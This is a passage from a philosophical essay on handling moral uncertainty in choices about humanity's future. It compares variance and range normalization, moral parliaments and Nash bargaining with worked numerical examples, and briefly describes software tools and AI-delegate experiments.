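Max-mean and mean-min are easy to reject. Suppose one theory gives four options the values 0, 0, 0 and −10, and another gives them 0, 0, 0 and 10. The two are mirror images, so a method that gives theories equal say should treat their differences as equally large. But the distance from the mean to the maximum is 2.5 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Max-mean rescales the theories to make these distances equal, which gives the first theory three times the influence of the second, and mean-min does the reverse.

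The case against giving every theory the same range concerns theories that sort options into two classes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine that Sophie can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which value can go no higher than that of ten billion happy lives and no lower than that of ten billion lives of agony. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent.

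Variance does better than range because few options are near the utilitarian limits, so the theory's standard deviation is small compared with its range. The rarer such options are, the greater the improvement. Suppose that one option in a million is at a limit and the rest make almost no difference. The utilitarian standard deviation is then about ten million lives, and saving a family of four is worth 0.0000004 of it. If half of all options break an absolute rule, lying is 2 standard deviations worse than not lying on the absolutist theory. Utilitarianism has a thousand times as much relative influence as it had when the theories were given the same range, but if Sophie has 1 per cent credence in absolutism, she is still not allowed to lie.

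### Two arguments for variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer two precise definitions of equal say and argue that each supports giving every theory the same variance, so their case does not rest on examples.

Their first argument is geometric. If there are n options, a theory's values for them are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that rate all options equally good lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on any decision. They measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest point on that line. In one example, a theory gives two options the values −4 and 1. The nearest point on the diagonal is (−1.5, −1.5), at a distance of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.54. Another theory gives the options 3 and 4, and is only about 0.71 from the diagonal, so it has a fifth of the say. For a fixed number of options, the distance is proportional to the standard deviation,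 so giving theories equal say means giving them equal variance.

The argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each coordinate, as when walking city blocks, the same reasoning supports equalizing the average distance from the median option. If only the largest difference counts, it supports equalizing the range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that straight-line distance is the only one of these measures that treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that it is not obviously correct.

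Their second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election if every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. Suppose we add a tiny amount of credence to a theory without knowing how the rest is divided. Take two options whose values differ by d on that theory. The chance that the extra credence reverses their overall ranking is proportional to d, because a larger difference can overcome a larger gap between the options. When the ranking does reverse, the chosen option is better by d on that theory. The expected gain is therefore proportional to d². The average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so extra credence benefits every theory equally only if their variances are equal.

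The argument depends on counting how much a theory gains from being decisive. If only the chance of being decisive matters, d² becomes d, and the argument supports equalizing the average difference between pairs of options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reasonably find it more natural to count the gain too, since a utilitarian cares less about prevailing in a decision about a pinprick than in one about a million deaths. They also have to measure the gain on the normalized scale they use to make the choice, because a theory has no other scale that could be compared with its rivals'.

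The proof assumes two kinds of ignorance that a society choosing its future would not have. First, it assumes that each option's availability is independent of which others are available, but a society able to settle a thousand star systems can usually settle 999. Second, it assumes that nobody knows how credence is divided. If a society knows that two views have 51 and 49 per cent, a little more credence in the smaller one does not change the result of a choice between two options. Equal variance gives the views equal power on average across hypothetical divisions of credence, which may not help the minority view under the actual division.

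MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that variance is the best statistical method because it is the only one that both arguments support. However, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by a collaborator on the same research, describes the work as a failure in one sense, because no method was clearly superior in every way. It also notes that range, the simplest method, has the best formal properties. Duplicate options and irrelevant information can change the variance but not the range.

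Irrelevant information can change how much influence a theory has. Suppose a society must decide whether to settle other stars and whether to keep elections. Only settlement matters on one theory, and only elections matter on the other. Each theory gives its preferred answer 1 and the other answer 0, so each has a standard deviation of 0.5 over the four possible plans. Before deciding about settlement, the society will learn whether a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected, with equal probability. Its plans can now include settling only if the star is redder, or only if it is bluer, and both have an expected value of 0.5 on the first theory. If every plan counts equally, that theory's standard deviation falls to about 0.35, so giving both theories the same variance raises its influence by 41 per cent relative to the other. Yet the star's colour is irrelevant on both theories.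 One could avoid this by giving the new plans no weight in the calculation, but somebody would have to decide which information is irrelevant.

### A horror that nobody would choose

Adding a bad option can also reduce a theory's influence. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in T1, on which future A is worth 1 and future B is worth 0, and credence 0.4 in T2, which reverses these values. With only these two options, both theories have the same variance, and A has the higher expected value.

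Future C is worth −10 on T1 and 0.5 on T2. It is worse than B on both theories, so it is not a serious candidate, but adding it changes each theory's spread.

| Measure of spread | T1 | T2 | T1 divided by T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Max-mean | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Mean-min | 7 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Standard deviation | 4.97 | 0.41 | 12.2 |

Before rescaling, A and B differ by 1 on each theory. After dividing by the spread, A beats B only if T1's spread is less than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times T2's. T1's spread is larger than that under all four methods, so they all switch to B. Under variance voting, B scores 0.85, A scores −0.01 and C scores −0.85. A would win only if the agent's credence in T1 were above 92 per cent, or above 99 per cent if C were worth −100 on T1.

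T1 loses influence over the choice between A and B because C is horrific according to T1, even though T2 also ranks C below B and so C would not be chosen anyway. A defender could compare equal say to a budget, in which a theory that uses most of its influence to prevent horrors has less left for everything else. That would be fair if C might otherwise be chosen and only T1 counted against it.

Giving C a smaller share of the space of options helps only if the share is tiny. If A and B divide the rest equally, C reverses the result once its share exceeds about 0.3 per cent. Many people believe that some possible futures would be atrocious, and almost any list of futures will include a few of these. In the choice among acceptable futures, normalizing over such a list systematically gives those people's views less weight than views on which no future is very terrible.

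MacAskill and colleagues dismiss the related worry about tactical voting, arguing that theories are not agents and cannot misreport their own rankings. This is true for one person deliberating alone, but in a society the people who hold the theories are agents, and T2's supporters could win just by insisting that C be discussed.

### One decision at a time or all of them together

The example uses the narrow version of the method, which normalizes over the options in a single decision. The broad version equalizes the expected variance over all the decisions one might face. Adding C to one list then does not change the exchange rate between theories, although the prospect of horrors across all decisions still affects it.

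MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the broad version and prove that every narrow statistical method can give cyclical advice. With two options, any such method reduces to a majority vote weighted by credence. Suppose an agent has 0.4 credence in a theory that ranks C over B over A, 0.3 in one that ranks A over C over B, and 0.3 in one that ranks B over A over C. Offered A and B, she should choose B, because the theories that favour it have 0.7 of her credence. Offered B and C, she should choose C, also by 0.7 to 0.3. Offered A and C, she should choose A, by 0.6 to 0.4.

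The cycle would matter in practice if a society chose its future in stages. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, it ends with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends with A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends with B. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons can therefore choose any of the three futures.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also favour the broad version because it lets a decision, such as whether to lie, matter more on one theory than on another. Narrow normalization gives all theories the same spread in every decision.

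In their book, published the same year, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, although MacAskill and Ord helped write both works. They reply that normalization is only for theories that cannot be compared. There is no fact about which of these theories has more at stake in a decision, so the method cannot get this wrong. They doubt that cyclical choices leave anyone open to exploitation. Their solution to incomparability also requires narrow normalization, and they consider the broad version as impractical here as it is for the Borda rule. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede the difficulty but answer that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which need not be a procedure anyone could follow.

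### Who supplies a prior over futures

The broad version needs a probability for every decision one might face. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose using the agent's fundamental prior, which is the set of credences she would have before considering any evidence. Her present credences would be unsuitable because the exchange rate between theories would then change whenever she learned something or made a decision.

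The prior can matter as much as the credences in the theories. Consider three kinds of future: extinction, modest survival and the best feasible future. Compared with the best future, modest survival is worth almost nothing on a linear view but almost as much on a bounded view with a low limit. Suppose the prior probability of extinction is one half. On a scale from extinction at 0 to the best future at 1, the bounded view then has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the gap between those two futures is about 2 standard deviations. On the linear view, the gap depends on the prior probability of the best future. It is about 10 standard deviations if that probability is 1 per cent, and about 1,000 if it is one in a million. In the latter case, the linear view has about 500 times the bounded view's influence over whether to risk extinction for the best future, because the prior assigns that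 future such a low probability.

Some methods avoid a prior by giving particular futures the same values on every theory, such as −1 for the worst feasible future and 1 for the best. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all such methods for the same reason they reject matching views at extinction and the best future. Under these methods too, discovering that the universe is far larger than people had thought would have made the linear view nearly irrelevant to choices that do not involve the extra galaxies.

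They find variance more plausible, provided one calculates it from a fixed prior. Otherwise the same objection applies, because someone who updated her probabilities after the discovery would also increase the linear view's standard deviation and so reduce its influence.

But fixing the prior only moves the effect earlier. Suppose the prior initially assigns probability 1 to a universe with 20 billion reachable galaxies, in which humanity is equally likely to fill them all or go extinct. On the linear view, the gap between these outcomes is 2 standard deviations. Suppose instead that the prior assigns 1 per cent probability to a universe a billion times larger, with the same two possible outcomes. The linear view's standard deviation is then about 140 million times as large, and its influence over what happens to our 20 billion galaxies is smaller by the same factor. This happens without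 any new discovery, and even if the larger universe doesn't exist. The example is a precise version of the counterargument Moorhouse and MacAskill mention, that unbounded views should have most of their influence in universes with far more potential value than ours.

Some priors make it impossible to give every theory the same variance. Range cannot be applied to all possible options on the total view, since there is no best one, and MacAskill and colleagues consider it an advantage of variance that it can handle many unbounded theories. But it can do so only if the probability of very good outcomes falls fast enough as their value rises. Suppose that the possible values are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and that the prior gives the kth value a probability of 2/3ᵏ. The mean is 4, but the variance is infinite, so no rescaling can make it equal to the finite variance of another theory.

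One person may have a fundamental prior, though she could hardly report it. If probability is subjective, her prior is a brute fact about her psychology; if it is objective, rationality constrains her prior, but philosophers disagree about how. A society has no such prior, and its members would have good reason to argue about which to use, because each view gains from some priors and loses from others. Members could pool their priors, but pooling opinions about every possible future would raise all the problems of pooling moral credences. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that combining people's preferences requires a shared set of probabilities anyway. That is a fair point about probabilities people use to predict results, but here the same probabilities also determine how much each person's values count.

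### Singer against Dudeism

Baker objects to the ideal of equal say itself. He imagines an agent with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what affluent people owe to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that is based on the film *The Big Lebowski* and mainly teaches people to take it easy. It seems clear that she should spend much more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling and drinking White Russians. But normalization gives Dudeism as much say as Singer's view. In a straight choice between charity and bowling, narrow normalization produces a tie, and it would favour bowling if her credence in Dudeism were 51 per cent.

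Broad normalization does not remove the difficulty. It allows some decisions to matter more than others within Dudeism, but it scales up the whole theory until its variance equals that of Singer's view. If relaxing matters most in Dudeism, the choice between charity and bowling will be among its most important decisions.

MacAskill and colleagues have a better reply: normalization is only for theories that cannot be compared. They think it obvious that our obligation to give is much stronger if Singer is right than if he is wrong, at least when the two views differ about nothing else. If the agent can compare Singer's view with Dudeism in the same way, she should use ordinary MEC and give to charity. This answers the example but does not protect against fanaticism, because a theory with enormous stakes would also keep them wherever comparison is possible. Baker concludes that it is hard to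 see how any version of MEC could be sensitive to stakes without being fanatical.

The objection applies to views of the future too. On one view, filling the galaxy with settlements would be slightly vulgar, and on another it would give trillions of people lives worth living. If that slight distaste is the strongest judgement in the first view, normalization gives it as much weight as the loss of all those lives. This won't trouble someone who denies that the two can be compared, but few people who use words like "slight" really think comparison is impossible.

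### Plans that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson (2022) had earlier defended My Favourite Theory, but in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* he argues that it shares a defect with the narrow versions of range and variance normalization. The defect, he says, arises even if theories cannot be compared.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she does not know which. She will then choose between a risky option and a safe one, and their values will depend on which theory the argument favoured.

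| | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option, if the argument favours T1 | 5 | 1 |
| Risky option, if the argument favours T2 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe option, in either case | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the argument favours, it has 0.6 of her credence and ranks the risky option first. Since there are only two options, under narrow normalization she should take the risky one. But she can evaluate the plan of doing so before she reads the argument. If T1 is true, the argument has a 0.6 probability of favouring T1, so the plan's expected value on T1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on T2. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both. The method therefore leads her to follow a plan that she could know in advance is worse on every theory she takes seriously. This objection compares values only within each theory, so a sceptic about comparisons between theories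 cannot dismiss it.

Gustafsson offers a second case to answer the objection that the stakes of a choice rarely depend on which moral argument is sound. In this case, a random event unrelated to the argument determines which of two choices the agent faces. With the same change in credence, normalization leads to a plan worth 5.3 on each theory, while always playing safe would be worth 6.

The agent could avoid the problem by normalizing over whole plans at the start and then keeping to the plan she chose. Range normalization would then select the safe plan. Gustafsson objects that she would be ignoring moral evidence she has received since then and basing her decisions on options she no longer has. He sees no reason why the normalization at one moment should determine what she ought to do at all later ones.

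Another reply is to normalize over all possible options using a prior. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors she once had. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues adopt the measure without independent justification.

Gustafsson observes that MEC avoids these dominated plans as long as the exchange rate between theories never changes, even if the rate is arbitrary. In the example, a fixed rate of one to one gives the risky option an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 after either piece of news, so the agent plays safe. Broad normalization with a fixed prior also sets a constant rate, so it has the same advantage. A society could avoid such plans by choosing a prior and never revising it, but later generations would have to accept an exchange rate based on their ancestors' guesses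 about which futures were possible.

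## The moral parliament

Normalization rescales the values of moral theories to give each theory equal influence. In a moral parliament, each theory instead gets seats in proportion to the credence assigned to it, and imaginary delegates bargain over how to vote.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sketched the moral parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, while working on the problem with Toby Ord. He called it a metaphor and did not think it exactly correct. Under his proposal, you should do whatever the parliament's delegates decide. If you have 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 90 per cent in egoism, Bostrom thought you might donate part of your income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and otherwise live selfishly. The utilitarian delegates would get those donations by giving up their influence over everything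 else.

People cited the sketch for years before anyone developed it in detail. richard_ngo (2019) asked an online forum *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, and the replies contained little beyond one preprint. Newberry and Ord set out the approach formally two years later.

### How the parliament decides

In a parliament of a hundred delegates, a theory gets one seat for each percentage point of credence. A session starts with a motion and a list of options. Before voting, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote on each motion.

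Newberry and Ord recommend proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In an ordinary plurality vote, 51 delegates who agree can ignore the other 49. With proportional chances, those 49 votes give their option a 49 per cent chance of winning, so the larger group has good reason to look for an option both sides like.

A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost everybody opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore adopt a device from Bostrom's sketch, in which the delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real legislators would eventually notice, but because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't.

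### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between three meals and divides her credence among four views. On Human Welfare, only human welfare matters. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, and Animal Welfare counts both. No Pork is a deontological view that forbids eating pork.

| View | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
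|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| No Pork | 20 | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

She should order the pie under My Favourite Theory and the linguine under My Favourite Option, since the linguine is permissible on views with half her credence. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, and MEC probably would too. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly opposes the curry, though few would choose it first. Since every vote for a meal raises its apparent chance of winning, the pie's opponents have a reason to bargain votes away from it, as the Animal Welfare delegates do with the linguine.

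Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example is not detailed enough for a formal verdict, but it is harder for the curry to win than they suggest. Kira would enjoy the curry least, so it is the worst meal according to Human Welfare, and that view's 40 delegates gain nothing by switching to it unless others offer them something in a different decision. If dinner is the only motion, a deal on the linguine looks more likely, because 70 delegates prefer it to the curry and the No Pork delegates accept either. If there is no deal and the No Pork delegates vote for the curry, the pie wins with 40 votes, against 30 each for the linguine and the curry. The curry therefore needs trades involving other motions to win, and the example leaves these out.

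### Stakes and compromises

A theory does not get more seats because it assigns higher stakes. Multiplying the growth view's values by 1,000 reversed MEC's verdict on settling other stars, but it has no effect in a parliament, because that view's delegates would still rank all options and gambles in the same order and accept the same deals. Baker's fanatical theory, with a credence of 0.00001, would have one seat in 100,000. Delegates can still concentrate their bargaining on the motions that matter most under their own theory, and this requires no exchange rate between theories.

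Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. Suppose two theories assign these values to three futures:

| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Future A | 10 | 1 |
| Future B | 1 | 10 |
| Future C | 6 | 6 |

If the theories' units are equal, MEC selects C only when credence in T1 is between about 44 and 56 per cent. At 70 per cent, A has the higher expected choiceworthiness, at 7.3 compared with 6 for C.

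Suppose T1 has 70 delegates and T2 has 30, and each delegate maximizes expected value on their own theory. If they all vote for their favourite, the expected lottery is worth 7.3 on T1 and 3.7 on T2. Both sides can do better if 40 of T1's delegates vote for A and everyone else votes for C. The lottery is then worth 7.6 on T1 and 4 on T2, and C wins the plurality vote by 60 to 40. If the delegates always find deals that can't be improved for both sides, C wins whenever T1 has between about 28 and 72 per cent of the seats.

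If C were worth only 5 on each theory, MEC would never choose it, whatever the credences and the exchange rate. Newberry and Ord think some versions of the parliament could still choose such a compromise. But delegates who maximize expected value would not agree to it, because no division of seats makes C better on both theories than the lottery between A and B. With equal seats, that lottery is worth 5.5 on each. To agree to C, the delegates would have to be averse to risk, which is a further assumption about how to represent a theory.

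### Who frames the motions

Newberry and Ord would leave the choice of motions to common sense. Bostrom had earlier admitted that he and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. His comment is quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong.

One participant in that discussion pointed out that the delegates have nothing to trade when there is only one decision between two options. The larger side then wins, as with normalization, however much is at stake for the smaller one.

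Others suggested adding dummy motions that would never be carried out, so that the minority's delegates would have votes to trade, or having delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise. Both ideas would help minorities, but they make the list of motions even more important. If one motion concerns settling other stars and nine concern life on Earth, delegates who care only about space can trade away their votes on the nine without losing anything they care about, while delegates who care equally about all ten have no such votes to offer. Splitting the question of settlement into nine motions and combining the nine about Earth into one would reverse the advantage.

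### One decision or all of them

Like narrow normalization, a parliament can produce cycles. Newberry and Ord give a standard Condorcet example in which three theories each have a third of the seats.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

In a choice between A and B alone, T1 and T3 favour A, which wins with two thirds of the votes. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect.

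Deciding motions separately can also leave every theory worse off. Suppose each of three motions would take 10 points from a different theory and give the other two 1 point each. Every motion passes with two thirds of the vote, leaving each theory at 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. Rejecting all three would have left each theory at 0. Delegates would agree to do that if they considered the motions together, but they cannot make that deal when they see only one motion at a time.

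Newberry and Ord observe that the problem shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together. It would disappear if the parliament settled every possible decision in one session, but nobody could work out what such a session would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament for decisions with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. They also argue that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting some intransitivity, citing an earlier version of Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma.

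A society choosing between whole futures is attempting something close to the single all-inclusive session, which creates a puzzle that Wei Dai, replying to richard_ngo, called "a central open problem in the moral parliament model". Suppose a linear view and a view concerned only with people now alive have 50 delegates each, and the reachable universe is equally likely to be small or vast. On the linear view, nearly all value depends on the vast case, so its delegates would trade all 50 of their votes in the small case for 45 of the other side's votes in the vast one. The other delegates would accept, since both cases matter equally to them and they gain five votes overall. If the universe turns out to be small, the linear view has no votes, although it still has half the credence.

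One could hold delegates only to deals they would have made if they had known what we know now. That would restore the linear view's votes but cancel a deal that both sides expected to benefit from.

### Delegates who refuse to trade

The procedure favors theories whose delegates will compromise. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion suggested representing a deontological theory by delegates who always vote for the one right option and never bargain. Suppose they have 30 seats and two rival theories have 35 each. The rivals can trade support and win every vote with 70 seats, so the deontological delegates win only when others already agree with them. If the deontological delegates had 51 of the 100 seats, they would win every vote.

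A real lottery would be much better for the absolutist delegates, because it would give their option a 30 per cent chance each time. The plurality vote removes that chance, and unlike other minorities, they have not used it to bargain for concessions. Newberry and Ord expect delegates to compromise on the lesser evil when every theory can identify one. But an absolutist may agree on which evil is lesser and still think it wrong to vote for either.

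Delegates who are willing to make threats pose the opposite problem. If a lottery decides the outcome, one delegate in a hundred can give a horrific future a 1 per cent chance of winning by voting for it. Other delegates might concede a great deal to prevent that, and a delegate whose theory attaches no importance to the suffering involved loses little by making the threat. Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail but had no full definition of it. Telling a threat from hard bargaining requires knowing what delegates would do without a deal, a baseline that formal bargaining methods such as the Nash solution also need.

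### What the majority keeps

Delegates bargain over chances because they believe a lottery will decide the outcome, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. In the example of the three futures, suppose T1 has 80 delegates and T2 has 20. They might agree on 60 votes for A and 40 for the compromise, C. T2's delegates think this deal gives them a 40 per cent chance of C and is worth 3 to them overall, but A wins and they get 1. If T1 has 70 delegates instead, the deception hurts T1. Its delegates expect 7.6 from the deal and get 6, which is less than the 7.3 they expected without one.

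A majority could also exclude its rivals permanently. A participant in the LessWrong discussion reported that two workshops had tried and failed to prevent this in a parliament that must design a more powerful AI as its successor. If a successor represents only some of the theories, those theories will still support it. Delegates who fear exclusion might agree in advance not to propose excluding anyone, but the participant who suggested this thought some would refuse, hoping to exclude their opponents first.

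A society could not use the secret plurality vote, because its representatives would know the rules. They could hold a real lottery, which would protect minorities but might commit everyone to a future that 95 per cent of people oppose. A choice about the long-run future may happen only once, so there may be no later draws to even out the luck. If the representatives openly used plurality voting, a united majority would have no reason to bargain, except over motions that it could not pass alone or cared little about.

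### The problem of ideal governance

Newberry and Ord admit that a full and acceptable specification of the moral parliament may be "roughly equivalent to solving the problem of ideal governance". MEC can follow the established model of expected utility theory, but real parliaments differ from one another in almost every respect, and political theorists have not agreed on the best design.

They reply that this challenges the approach but does not refute it. Imaginary parliaments can also avoid some difficulties of real ones, because we can stipulate that delegates never misrepresent their preferences. They add that people may find it easier to imagine a debate than to calculate expected choiceworthiness, so a parliament could help them make better decisions even if MEC is the correct standard.

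This is a good defence of the parliament as an aid to one person's thinking, but a much weaker one for a group whose members disagree. Each member would have to guess what the delegates would agree to, and that guess would probably reflect the member's own sympathies.

### Parliaments in software

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built a Moral Parliament Tool for donors that replaces the imaginary debate with explicit calculations. Each worldview has an attitude to risk and a set of weights, from 0 to 1, for things such as animals, future people, pleasure and justice. The tool describes 19 hypothetical charitable projects by the kinds of value they promote, their scale and their chance of success, and calculates how strongly each worldview supports each project. Users then distribute the seats among the worldviews and choose a rule for dividing the money.

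Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Utilitarians of various kinds had two thirds of the seats in the model parliament. It considered nine projects, three each on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

| Rule | Recommended allocation |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Reducing catastrophic risks |
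| MEC | Shrimp welfare and reducing risks from AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mixture, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace, in which each worldview spends its own share | A very wide mixture |
| Nash bargaining | Nearly the same as the marketplace |

The delegates and projects stayed the same, so the differences come entirely from the rules. Davis (2025), the organization's chief executive, argues that confident conclusions about which causes are best depend on particular methods for handling moral uncertainty, and that the evidence for those methods is weak.

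Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues applied the same approach to public health in a later version, *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. They gave equal representation to six worldviews, including a utilitarian, a libertarian and one that gives priority to people in immediate danger. In one test, the parliament had a budget to divide among five projects to combat COVID-19. MEC gave everything to vaccine research, because the two worldviews that favoured it did so very strongly. The Borda rule selected vaccine outreach. Approval voting divided the money between those two projects, although only half the delegates approved of the result. Maximin, which here means making the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible, spread the money fairly evenly.

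Those results assume that each additional dollar does as much good as the last. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports that when returns diminish, MEC gives only a slight majority of the money to vaccine projects, and maximin shifts towards antiviral drugs. Adding more utilitarian delegates, and more who want to transform health systems, moves money towards vaccines. Clatterbuck and colleagues found that such changes affect allocations less under bargaining rules than under other rules, because each minority still controls part of the budget.

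These tools test voting and bargaining rules more than Newberry and Ord's procedure. None of the eight rules in the healthcare version is proportional chances voting. Users also fix the list of projects in advance, so delegates cannot propose a compromise. Clatterbuck and colleagues gave all the projects the same scale, which removed one major source of unequal stakes. They acknowledge that adding up scores may misrepresent absolute prohibitions, and Rethink Priorities notes that deontologists might behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament.

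Other projects give the delegates' role to AI models. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a parliament in which models represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and have an incentive to propose motions that the others can accept. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* (2026) used six delegates to write constitutions for a future superintelligence. Five represented ethical traditions such as Kantianism and the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and the sixth represented norms that distant civilizations might share without communicating. The project varied the sixth delegate's voting weight from 0 to 90 per cent and tested how the resulting constitutions affected several AI models' choices in 30 moral dilemmas. With the constitution written at 90 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro chose the option in line with those norms 17 percentage points more often, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 3 points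 more often.

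## Bargaining and dividing the future into shares

A moral parliament's decision depends on which of many possible deals its delegates make. Economists have an exact theory of bargaining that singles out one deal, and *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies it directly to moral theories, without voting. Other philosophers have used bargaining to defend the simpler idea of giving each view a share of the resources and using that share as the view recommends.

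### The Nash solution

The standard solution to bargaining problems comes from the mathematician John Nash. Let dᵢ be the value, on theory Tᵢ, of the disagreement point, which is what would happen if bargaining failed. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, one should choose the option A with the highest score N(A), where

N(A) = (CW₁(A) − d₁)^C(T₁) × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^C(T₂) × … × (CWₙ(A) − dₙ)^C(Tₙ)

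Each bracket contains a theory's gain over the disagreement point, and the exponent is the credence in that theory. An option is eligible only if no theory ranks it below the disagreement point. Lotteries between options are eligible too, and each theory values a lottery at its expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the rule therefore has the same trouble as MEC with theories that reject expected value.

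They give an example with two theories and three options, in which the disagreement point is worth 0 on both theories.

| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Under the Nash rule, the compromise, B, wins whenever credence in T1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. MEC gives the same result if we take these numbers at face value, but the two methods differ outside that range. At a credence of 0.8 in T1, the expected choiceworthiness of A is 0.8, against 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so A is the best option under MEC. Under the Nash rule, A scores zero because the score is a product and A offers no gain on T2. B scores 0.7. The best choice is a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. It is worth 0.8 on T1 and about 0.47 on T2, so it scores 0.8^0.8 × 0.47^0.2, or about 0.72.

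The rule needs no common unit. If we multiply all of T2's values by 1,000, every option's score rises by the same factor, 1,000^0.2, or about 4, so the order stays the same. Under MEC, the same change would make C the winner. Adding a constant to a theory's values also changes nothing, because it raises the disagreement point by the same amount.

Splitting a theory into identical copies also changes nothing. This property is called clone independence, and My Favourite Theory lacks it. If T1 is split into two copies with credences of 0.5 and 0.3, its gain x enters the product as x^0.5 × x^0.3, which equals x^0.8.

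Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so doubling a small gain counts as much as doubling a large one. This favours options that leave every theory with something. When there are only two options and the disagreement point is each theory's worst case, the rule selects a lottery that weights each option by the credence in the theories that favour it. If a society has 51 per cent credence in a view that favours settling other stars and 49 per cent in one that opposes it, the second view gets a 49 per cent chance of prevailing, whereas normalizing over the two options would give it no chance.

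Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this preference for compromise takes the wrong form. They imagine James, who is unsure whether to fund work on poverty or on animal welfare. If value is proportional to money on both of his theories, the rule permits him to split the budget in proportion to his credence in each. But it treats tossing a weighted coin for the whole budget as equally good, and they doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. Likewise, if two views of the future both value galaxies in proportion to their number, dividing the galaxies 60–40 is no better under the rule than a lottery that gives one view a 60 per cent chance of getting them all and the other a 40 per cent chance.

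### What happens if bargaining fails

When people bargain, there is a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so somebody has to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three main candidates: each theory's worst case, a "random dictator" lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with probability equal to the credence in that theory, and doing nothing. The choice matters a great deal. In the example, suppose that credence in T1 is 0.8 and that doing nothing is worth 0 on T1 but 0.6 on T2.

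| Disagreement point | Nash solution | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory's worst case (0, 0) | One third A, two thirds B | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Random dictator (0.8, 0.2) | 64 per cent A, 36 per cent B | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Doing nothing (0, 0.6) | B for certain | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A theory has a stronger bargaining position when it has less to lose if no deal is reached. If the fallback is a random dictator, which would usually select T1's favourite option, T1 has little need of a deal. If the fallback is doing nothing, views that are fairly content with inaction have the advantage. In a choice about space, for example, that would help people who want other worlds left alone, and advocates of settlement would be unlikely to accept it as a neutral starting point.

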